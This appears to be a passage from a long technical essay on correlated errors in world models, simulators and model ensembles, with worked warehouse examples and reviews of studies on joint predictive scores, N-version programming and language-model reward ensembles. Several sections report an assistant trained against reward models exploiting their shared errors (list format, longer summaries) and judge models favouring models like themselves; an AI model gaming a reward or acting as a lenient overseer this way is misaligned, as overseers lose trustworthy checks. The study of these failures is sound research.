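The difference between a prediction and a result also includes the day's common offset and ordinary luck, and both can make the estimate of ρ much too low. In the warehouse, the recurring variance is 300 and the simulator's noise variance is 100, so ρ is 300/400, or 0.75. If the daily offset and daily luck each have a variance of 1,200, testers who leave them in will calculate 300/2,800, or about 0.11. They would then believe that a long run of decisions can count as up to about nine independent ones, when the real limit is 1.33.

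Comparing several kinds of plan in the same situation removes the offset they share. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (Sanabria, 2026) also subtracts one plan's cost from another's to choose where to station ambulances and delivery vehicles. The planner has to compute both costs for the same day, because separate forecasts of demand and travel time don't show how demand and travel time vary together.

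If the warehouse can run only one plan a day, the testers should at least assign plans to days at random. Otherwise, if all the narrow-aisle trials fall in December, December's offset will look like a recurring error of narrow-aisle plans.

Luck makes the estimate of V_s less precise but doesn't bias it. Luck does inflate V_e, so the testers have to measure it separately and subtract it. They can measure it by repeating one action from the same starting position, if they can restore that position. With a hand-written simulator, they can instead measure the simulator's noise directly by rerunning each prediction with new random numbers. The worked example assumes that the testers have already removed both offsets and luck.

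### Precision depends on the number of kinds

Mondal and colleagues compare eight confidence intervals for ρ. One of them, Searle's, is exact if the errors are normal. It starts from the ratio of the two mean squares, here 4.0, and divides it by the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the F distribution with 19 and 580 degrees of freedom, which are about 1.75 and 0.47. Each result R gives one limit for ρ:

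(R − 1)/(R + k − 1)

The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from 0.041 to 0.202, so 1,000 decisions of one kind could count as anywhere from 5 to 24 independent ones. The most commonly used interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.021 to 0.160. Mondal and colleagues point out that this interval has poor statistical properties, and in this case its upper limit is too low.

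The table shows the interval that other test designs would give if they produced the same estimate of 0.09.

| Kinds of plan | Trials of each | Total trials | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 0.041 to 0.202 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 | 0.040 to 0.170 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 0.009 to 0.181 |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 0.053 to 0.178 |
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 0.071 to 0.116 |

Running ten times as many trials of the same 20 kinds narrows the interval by only about a fifth, while testing ten times as many kinds narrows it by almost three quarters. Even unlimited trials of 20 kinds would leave an interval from 0.055 to 0.176, because the testers would know each recurring error exactly but have only 20 of them to estimate a variance from. Each kind still needs enough trials to distinguish a recurring error from noise, and three are too few. For a fixed total number of trials, the usual approximation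 to the standard error is smallest at 1 + 1/ρ trials per kind, which is 12 here.

The between-kind mean square can also be smaller than the within-kind one by chance, which makes the estimate of V_s negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but a zero estimate doesn't show that the errors are independent. If the two mean squares were equal in the 20-by-30 design, the upper limit for ρ would still be 0.037, and 1,000 decisions might count as only 26 independent ones.

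### A check that needs only logs

A system that has run for some time already has a log of predictions and outcomes. Someone can sort the log by kind of plan, cut each kind's record into blocks of L decisions, and add up the errors in each block. After subtracting the overall average, the variance of these sums should be

L × V_e + L² × V_s

because fresh errors add their variances, while a recurring error s contributes L × s to the sum. The variance grows in proportion to the block length if all errors are independent, and to its square if they are fully shared.

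| Block length | All errors independent | Worked example (ρ = 0.09) | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 110 |
| 30 | 33 | 120 | 990 |

In the worked example, the variance at a length of 30 is 120. Dividing it by 30 gives 4.0, which equals the between-kind mean square.

One can also divide the log into consecutive blocks of time, which requires no categories and shows how long errors last. If an error typically lasts ten days before changing, the variance of the block totals grows roughly with the square of block length when blocks are much shorter than ten days, and roughly in proportion to block length when they are much longer.

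Subtracting the average error first is essential because the log contains only plans the program chose. With ten equally good options, the errors of the chosen plans average 1.54σ even if every error is fresh. The sum over a block then averages 1.54σ × L, so selection alone makes its square grow with L². But the subtraction also removes any error that stayed constant through the whole log. If the program used the narrow aisles every day for a year, every block contains the same overestimate, and the variance between blocks doesn't show it. That overestimate is part of the average shortfall, along with the constant offset and the optimizer's curse, and the three can't be separated using the log alone.

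Long blocks are also scarce. A log of 1,000 decisions has only ten blocks of 100, so the estimated variance is uncertain by nearly half.

### Ordinary and selected actions

A test on the plans managers normally choose may not predict how errors will add up when an optimizer chooses the plans. In the worked example, if managers spread 1,000 decisions evenly over the 20 kinds, each decision shares its recurring error with only 49 of the other 999, and the 1,000 decisions count as about 183 independent ones. If the optimizer always uses the same kind, they count as 11, although V_s and V_e are the same in both cases.

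The variances may differ too. Jia and colleagues found that a demonstration chosen without the model turned out better than predicted, while the planner's choice turned out worse. For this kind of reason, *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) measures how image noise affects a model's errors under recorded actions and separately analyzes the action sequences a planner considered, rather than inferring one result from the other.

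Testing only the winning plans isn't enough either, because it would understate how strongly the error of any one kind of plan recurs. With ten kinds of plan, a fresh search every morning and ρ = 0.1, the errors of the winning plans have a correlation of only about 0.03, because a different kind usually wins the next day. The understatement would matter as soon as the program began to favour one kind.

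The testers can sample both groups without handing the warehouse over to the optimizer:

1. They freeze the model and let the optimizer propose plans for 1,000 recorded mornings, without carrying any of them out.
2. They sort the proposals by kind and draw a random sample from each, including extra trials of unfamiliar kinds.
3. They draw a second sample from the plans that managers chose on the same mornings.
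4. They run both samples where a mistake costs little, for example on a closed part of the floor with a person at the stop switch.
5. They weight each result by the number of proposals it represents.

The weights matter because the testers deliberately oversample unfamiliar plans. Suppose 900 of the optimizer's plans are familiar and overrated by 2 orders on average, and 100 are unfamiliar and overrated by 20. If the testers run 30 of each, the unweighted average is 11 orders, but the correct average over all 1,000 plans is 3.8.

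Testers can miss the error they are looking for if they test only in safe conditions. If the simulator underestimates stopping distances only at full speed, trials with slow robots won't reveal it. The testers can raise the speed in stages, but they can't measure errors at a speed they consider too dangerous to try.

It also helps to rerun the simulator on the selected plans with new random numbers. As in the earlier example of ten equally good plans, this removes only the noise that influenced the selection, so the remaining gap between the simulated and real outcomes contains the recurring error.

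### Errors that cross the categories

The estimate of ρ depends on how the testers define a kind of action. If decisions share an error but the testers don't group them together, the error looks like independent noise. Suppose half of the within-kind variance in the worked example comes from packaging, because the simulator overrates any plan that handles many shrink-wrapped pallets. If nobody recorded the packaging, the testers would still estimate ρ = 0.09. But among decisions with the same kind of plan and the same packaging, the recurring share is 0.6/1.1, or 0.55, and 1,000 of them count as fewer than two independent decisions. An optimizer can find and exploit the packaging error even if nobody has identified it.

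Learned world models make errors of this sort. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) changed the colours in images of a simulated block-pushing task while keeping the physical state the same. For the model DINO-WM, the colour change raised the prediction error by 0.050, compared with 0.003 when the model received the wrong action. For JEPA-WM, the figures were 0.017 and 0.003. A test that grouped trials only by action would treat this effect of colour as noise, although it would return whenever the lighting did. (These are errors in the models' compressed descriptions of the images, and they need not change the ranking of plans.)

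Varying several groupings at once helps separate their effects. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) did this for an AI system that assessed 1,000 complaints. Two language models each rewrote the complaints in the voices of 36 personas, and the test presented the possible remedies in six orders. Within a complaint, differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47 percent of the variance in the probability of a monetary remedy, while persona effects that held for both models accounted for only 1.6 percent. With only one rewriting model, the test could not have separated general persona effects from those that depended on that model's wording. Each combination occurred only once, so effects specific to a single combination could not be separated from noise.

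Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven tasks, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15 percent of the error, so comparing only models and prompts would have missed most of it. Their main analysis divides the squared error among its sources, which shows where errors are large but not whether they are in the same direction. Estimating ρ requires the sign of each error, because an overestimate of 20 orders and an underestimate of 20 have the same square.

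Testers can also search the leftover errors for groupings, such as by comparing trials from the same day or with the same equipment. But if they try 40 irrelevant groupings, each with a 2.5 percent chance of looking important, they should expect one false discovery. A grouping found this way therefore needs to be confirmed on new trials. Finer categories leave fewer trials in each, so they aren't always better.

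### Whether a model knows its own error correlations

Some world models give probabilities instead of single predictions, so they can in principle represent correlation between their errors. If two predictions depend on the same uncertain fact, the model should assign a higher probability to both failing than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Scoring one prediction at a time can't measure the correlation. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two coins. One is fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. For a single toss, the right prediction is 50 percent heads for both coins. For two tosses, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 25 percent with the fair coin, while with the other coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 50 percent.

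A joint score tests several predictions together. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, use the loss

−log(probability the model gave to the whole set of τ outcomes)

averaged over many sets. Suppose a model treats the second coin as fair. Its loss on one toss is 0.69, the same as for a model that understands the coin. On ten tosses its loss is 6.93, while that of the better model is still 0.69.

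Wen and colleagues also prove that a good joint score guarantees good decisions. Let d be the KL divergence between the model's joint prediction and the best possible one given the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on those τ outcomes, choosing by the model's prediction loses at most √(2d) on average. In the worked example with normal errors, a model that predicts each trial correctly on its own but treats ten trials of one kind as independent has d = 0.13. The bound on the loss is then 0.51, although the actual loss may be much smaller. When d exceeds 0.5, the bound is above 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer guarantees anything.

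The Neural Testbed compares methods on two-input classification problems generated by random neural networks. It trains each method on some of the data and measures the KL divergence of the method's predictions from the true probabilities on the rest.

| Method | Loss on single predictions | Loss on ten predictions together |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.128 | 1.356 |
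| Dropout (switching off random parts of a network) | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with a fixed random function added to each network | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling (drawing many plausible networks) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods were almost equal on single predictions but not on joint ones. The joint score, unlike the single-prediction score, also predicted how well a method did at choosing repeatedly among options and learning from the results. Langevin sampling needed far more computing than the others. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) later reported that adding a small network gave better joint predictions with less computing.

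The choice of test cases becomes important when there are many inputs. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, imagine a bag of 1,000 coins, each with its own unknown bias. If a test consists of ten tosses, each using a coin drawn at random from the bag, then in 96 percent of tests no coin appears twice. A model that ignores the link between tosses of the same coin therefore scores almost as well as the best possible model. Their solution, dyadic sampling, is to pick two inputs at random and draw all ten test cases from those two. Using only one input wouldn't work, because a model that wrongly links *all* coins would get a perfect score.

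In their logistic-regression example with five or more inputs, dyadic sampling needed only ten test cases to separate the best method from an uninformed one by a factor of two, while even 10,000 random cases weren't enough. On ten real datasets, the methods again differed little on single predictions and a lot on joint ones, and the joint scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those on the artificial problems. For the warehouse, a dyadic test would pick two kinds of plan at random and score ten trials drawn from them.

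Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, measure a model's correlations more directly. For two inputs x and x′, the model's predicted correlation is

Σ(x, x′)/(σ(x) × σ(x′))

where Σ is the predicted covariance and σ the predicted standard deviation. On artificial data with a known answer, one can compare these values with the true correlations. On real data, Wang, Sun and Grosse found that the accuracy of the separate predictions almost entirely determined the ordinary joint score. They therefore replace each model's means and standard deviations with those of a reference model and keep only its correlations:

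score = log N(y; μ_ref, D × C × D)

Here N is the normal density, y the real outcomes, C the model's correlation matrix, and D a diagonal matrix of the reference standard deviations. The score is computed on groups of five strongly correlated inputs because randomly chosen inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

Across eight datasets, dropout ranked worst of seven methods, even though it did well on separate predictions. Ensembles were among the best. This seems to conflict with the Neural Testbed, where a plain ensemble was no better than one network, but the two studies used different tasks and scores, and Wang, Sun and Grosse compared ensembles with other uncertainty methods rather than with a single network. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, 2026) finds that such disagreements are common. A method can rank first on one test of uncertainty and last on another, so researchers have to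 state which decision the estimate is for.

The energy score, a popular joint score, can fail to detect errors in the predicted dependence between variables, according to *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026), which uses weather-station data. The variogram score, which uses differences between pairs of variables, is more sensitive to these errors.

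Most of these tests use small prediction problems, not world models that guide a planner. They also can't reveal a possibility that the model leaves out. For example, a simulator in which robots can always pass each other gives no probability to two robots being unable to pass in a narrow aisle, so its errors there recur.

### What clean tests leave open

Suppose no robot came within a metre of a person in m independent trials. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

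p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* calls it the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 600 trials without an accident, the risk may still be 0.5 percent, or five accidents in 1,000 decisions.

Correlation weakens this bound. If 600 trials cover 20 kinds, with 30 trials of each, and failures of the same kind have correlation ρ_f, a simple adjustment replaces 600 with the effective number 600/(1 + 29ρ_f). The exact bound depends on how the risk varies between kinds, so the table also gives the result when the risk follows a beta distribution.

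| Correlation between failures of the same kind | Effective number of trials | Highest risk by effective number | Highest risk with a beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.09 | 165 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% | 14% |

Nobody can tell from the clean record which row applies, because estimating the correlation between failures requires some failures. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reported bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 because no child in the three trials had a treatment-related adverse event. The correlation between prediction errors isn't a substitute, since rare failures can be more or less correlated than everyday errors.

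Running more trials of the same kinds doesn't solve the problem. With 20 kinds and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 20/0.5, or 40, and 30 trials per kind already give 39. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* finds the same limit when estimating a percentage from 14 groups of patients. Groups of 51 are enough to keep the likely error within 10 percentage points if the correlation is 0.10, but no group size is large enough if it is 0.15.

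The bound also assumes that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If testers notice only half of all near-collisions, the bound doubles to 6/m. If the camera that supplied the model's training data also measures the test outcomes, a distortion in its view can make a wrong prediction look right.

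Tests can't reveal a bias in situations the testers never sampled, however many trials they run. For example, a clean record on dry floors puts no bound on errors on icy ones. A fault can also be rare enough for a test to miss and still be common in use. If one in a thousand kinds of plan has a serious fault, a test of 20 randomly chosen kinds has a 98 percent chance of missing it, while an optimizer that searches 1,000 kinds has a 63 percent chance of coming across it.

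## Can several models together reveal an error they share?

Comparing predictions with real outcomes takes hundreds of trials, and some of those trials are dangerous. Developers therefore often compare several models with one another instead. They train, say, five models on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data are plentiful, the five predictions should lie close together, and where the data are scarce, they should scatter. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the average of such an ensemble serves as the prediction, and the disagreement among its members serves as the estimate of uncertainty. A planner can then score each action by

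average prediction − κ × disagreement

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses this score, with κ = 0.01, in a system that ranks lists of items for users. The paper adds that the method leaves any bias common to all the members uncorrected.

### What disagreement leaves out

Let σ be the standard deviation of each model's error about a plan. Let r now stand for the correlation between two models' errors about the same plan, rather than between two plans' errors in one model. The error of model *m* can then be written as

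σ × (√r × C + √(1−r) × Uₘ)

where C is the same for all M models, each model has its own Uₘ, and all of these are independent with mean zero and variance 1.

Subtracting one model's prediction from another's cancels both the plan's true value and the shared error C. Only the models' own errors make their predictions differ, so the expected variance among the predictions is σ²(1−r). Averaging M predictions keeps all of C and divides the variance of the models' own errors by M, so the error of the average has variance σ²[r + (1−r)/M].

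| Correlation r between models | Disagreement | Error of the average of 5 models | Error of the average of 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 0.45σ | 0.10σ |
| 0.44 | 0.75σ | 0.75σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.8 | 0.45σ | 0.92σ | 0.90σ |
| 0.95 | 0.22σ | 0.98σ | 0.97σ |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |

If the models' errors are independent, their disagreement overstates the error of their average, so it is a cautious estimate. With five models, disagreement equals the average's error when the correlation between the models' errors is 0.44. At a correlation of 0.8, disagreement is only 0.45σ while the average's error is 0.92σ, and training another 95 models would hardly reduce that error.

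Suppose the warehouse program averages the predictions of five simulators, each with an error σ of 20 orders, and picks the plan with the highest average from ten equally good plans. It overestimates that plan by about 14 orders if the simulators' errors are independent, and by about 28 if the correlation r between their errors is 0.8. With a single simulator, it overestimates by about 31.

The penalty can even make the program favor plans that look good because of an error all the models share. Suppose all five simulators wrongly let robots pass each other in the narrow aisles. For a narrow-aisle plan that will ship 900 orders, they predict 915 on average and disagree by 2. For an unfamiliar plan that will ship 915, they predict 918 and disagree by 15. Without a penalty, the program picks the unfamiliar plan. With κ = 1, the narrow-aisle plan scores 913 and the unfamiliar plan scores 903,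 so the program picks the narrow-aisle plan and ships 15 fewer orders.

The predictions alone can't reveal r. If five simulators disagree by 20 orders, their errors could be independent with a σ of 20, and the average would be off by about 9 orders. Or r could be 0.8 and σ about 45, and then the average would be off by about 41. The five predictions would be equally far apart in both cases. Finding r takes real outcomes. If A is the mean squared error of the average and D is the variance among the predictions, then

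variance of the error common to all models = A − D/M

after subtracting ordinary luck from A. Luck affects the comparison with every model equally, so it would otherwise look like an error they all make.

### From one model to the next and from one day to the next

The correlation r measures how closely models agree on one plan, and the error correlation ρ measures how closely errors are related between decisions. Either can be high while the other is low, as these extreme cases show.

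| Source of the error | r between models | ρ between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order arrivals, drawn separately in every run | 0 | 0 |
| A bug in one simulator that always favours one kind of plan | 0 | 1 |
| A wrong forecast of today's popular items, which all the simulators read | 1 | 0 |
| A rule in every simulator that lets robots pass in narrow aisles | 1 | 1 |

Disagreement can reveal only the errors in the first two rows, and the last row is the most dangerous for a long run.

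Replacing the model regularly does not remove an error that every replacement shares. Suppose the warehouse trains a new simulator every night from a new random start and uses it the next morning. Each simulator's own errors last one day, but an error about narrow-aisle plans that all the simulators make recurs every day. If C depends only on the kind of plan, the errors on two mornings have correlation r, so ρ = r. With r = 0.8, a hundred decisions about the same kind of plan count as only about 1.25 independent ones. If the warehouse instead keeps one ensemble all season, the members' own errors also recur, though averaging makes them smaller.

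### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers tested the same idea decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference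 program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two cases. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in versions from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line (0 and 180 degrees).

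Using several versions still helped a great deal. Based on the published counts, at least two of three randomly chosen versions would fail together, and could defeat a majority vote, in about 37 of every million cases, compared with 702 failures for an average single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, but independent failures would have reduced the rate to about 1 in a million. Someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

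The programs were short, and most were written by students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Some advocates of N-version programming also criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams that never communicate can fail together. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarizes the idea, some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions fail independently on any given input, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

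(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is added whenever difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose every version fails on 1 percent of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together once in 10,000 cases. If instead one input in 50 is hard, with half of all versions failing on each hard input and none failing on the rest, two versions fail together once in 200 cases. On the hardest inputs, where θ is above one half, a majority vote of three versions is more likely to fail than a single version.

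Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in life-critical systems, because the required failure rates are too low to test.

### Reward models and language models

A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers optimize against these scores, so a reward model can be exploited just as a world model can. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much ensembles help. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times on the same preference data. With the resulting 25 reward models per size, they could compare ensembles whose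 members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

When one of the largest reward models tested chose the best of 64 summaries, a still larger reward model rated its choice above the original language model's summary 85.3 percent of the time. The figure rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble of five models that differed in fine-tuning, and to 90.0 percent with five that differed in pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. But a language model that had not seen those data also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models.

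The benefit was larger under heavy optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained an assistant against the reward models, with a KL penalty for departing from its original behaviour. For their smallest reward models, the evaluator's scores were as follows.

| Reward used in training | Best score at any penalty | Score at the weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, different fine-tuning | 1.50 | 0.04 |
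| Average of five, different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Ensembles with different pretraining therefore prevented most of the collapse, but they did not prevent exploitation of errors that all five members made. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were in list format, but about half of the assistant's answers were in that format after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers so far from the data that every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong way.

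Those networks had the same architecture and training procedure, but language models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the pairs had picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

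Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted human ratings to get each model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This is the most direct estimate of r among these results, but it is probably too high, because a mistake in a human rating counts as an error in every model. With r at 0.65, the average of five models would have an error of 0.85σ, while an estimate of that error based on their disagreement would be 0.59σ.

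More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the similarity measure accounts for each model's accuracy when estimating the agreement expected by chance. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to the answers. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones were more similar to equally accurate models from other developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend.

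Similarity also affects models that check other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the relationship remained after correcting for accuracy. A verifier that resembles the planner it checks will therefore tend to accept the planner's mistakes.

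These models are now old, but newer results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that failed on a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet on 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right.

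### Ensembles of world models

Quiz answers are only indirect evidence about world models. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested an ensemble of five predictors that forecasts the movements of a four-legged robot. When its developers train a policy, they subtract the predictors' disagreement from the reward. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, disagreement and real error had a rank correlation of 0.90, so it was a good guide to which predictions were worse. But the disagreement was far too small. The real value fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 percent of the time, rather than the expected 68 percent.

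One reason is that each predictor shares 89 percent of its parameters with the other four. The published code also feeds the average prediction back to all five at every step, so their forecasts can't drift apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own last prediction, as PETS can, the 4.6 percent rose to 33 percent.

Singh also trained new ensembles and compared their squared error with their squared disagreement on single-step forecasts. In the simple model above, the ratio of squared error to squared disagreement is r/(1−r) + 1/M, so the measured ratio gives a rough estimate of r.

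| Ensemble of five | Squared error divided by squared disagreement | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Published ensemble | 174 | 0.99 |
| New ensemble with mostly identical parameters | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| New ensemble of separately trained models | 2.6 | 0.71 |

The conversion counts any randomness in the robot's movement as error the models share, so the real values of r may be lower. The two lower rows are also based on only four test trajectories. Singh didn't train a policy, so the test doesn't show how much exploitation the penalty would have prevented.

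Disagreement is also less informative in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) trained five copies of a model from different seeds. Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.68 on actions like those of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 on random actions. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) likewise finds that larger disagreement generally goes with larger error inside the region that expert demonstrations cover. A planner searching for high scores often leaves that region, but its actions aren't random either, so neither correlation shows exactly how well the penalty would work during planning.

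### Re-scoring the winner with a second model

Developers can also have a second model re-estimate the value of the plan that the first one chose. Unlike a second run of the same simulator, a different model can correct more than the noise. Suppose the two models' errors are normal with correlation r. When the choosing model's error is e, the other model's error is r × e on average. For the best-looking of *n* equally good plans, the second estimate is therefore too high by

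r × σ × m(n)

In the warehouse, the simulator used to choose overrates the winner by 31 orders, and a second simulator with r = 0.8 overrates it by 25. The two estimates differ by only 6 orders, so a manager who took this gap for the whole overestimate would put the error at about a fifth of its actual size.

Over 100 mornings of step-by-step selection, re-scoring would lower the expected overestimate from 3,080 orders to about 2,460. If the second score also helps choose the plan, the second model's own errors influence the choice and raise its estimate further.

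Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect when they had other reward models re-score the best of 64 summaries.

| Model that scores the summary | Random summary | Best of 64 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| One with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| One with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Re-scoring with a model that had the same pretraining removed 11 percent of the apparent gain, while re-scoring with a differently pretrained model removed 24 percent. The remaining gain of 1.68 is partly real improvement and partly error common to both models, and comparing the models cannot separate the two.

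### Making the models differ

A remedy only helps with errors that it makes different between models.

| What differs between the models | Errors it can reveal | Errors that can remain common |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of training | Gaps in the data |
| Source of the data | Faults of one camera or one site | Situations missing from every source |
| Architecture | Limits of one kind of network | Mistakes in the data |
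| Simulator code | Programming bugs | Mistakes in the specification |
| Physical principle | Wrong assumptions in one theory | Wrong facts given to both models |

Differences between models or programs can also be smaller than they look. Goel and colleagues found signs that even Mamba, which has a very different architecture from most language models, may not add much diversity. Knight and Leveson's programmers wrote their code separately but made the same mistakes in geometry. None of these studies compared world models built on different physical principles, so it is unknown how much combining such models would lower r.

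Diversity can also reduce accuracy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded ensemble members for disagreeing during training. Their spread grew to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its earlier size, but the individual models became worse, which cancelled 93 to 106 percent of the benefit from the added spread.

A less accurate model can still be useful as a warning. Suppose the warehouse builds a crude second simulator from measured robot and aisle widths. Its errors have a standard deviation of 30 orders, compared with 20 for the main simulator, and r is 0.5. Averaging the two gives an error of about 22 orders, worse than the main simulator alone, and even the best weighting lowers it only to 19.6. But the crude simulator includes the fact that robots can't pass in narrow aisles. Its predictions for plans that rely on passing will be much lower than the main simulator's,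 and the manager can use that gap to decide which plans to test on the real floor.

Knight and Leveson recommend looking for such differences deliberately instead of hoping that separate teams will produce them by chance. They point out that hardware engineers study how redundant parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent it.

*RubricWorld* (2026) limits the harm from errors its models share by using the models only to choose which changes to test. The system improves the written instructions that a language model follows when it grades answers. Five models predict the effect of each proposed change, and the system uses their average and disagreement to decide which changes to try. It adopts a change only after testing it on fresh observations. If all five models make the same mistake, the system may waste tests or overlook a good change, but it won't adopt a bad one just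 because the models agree.
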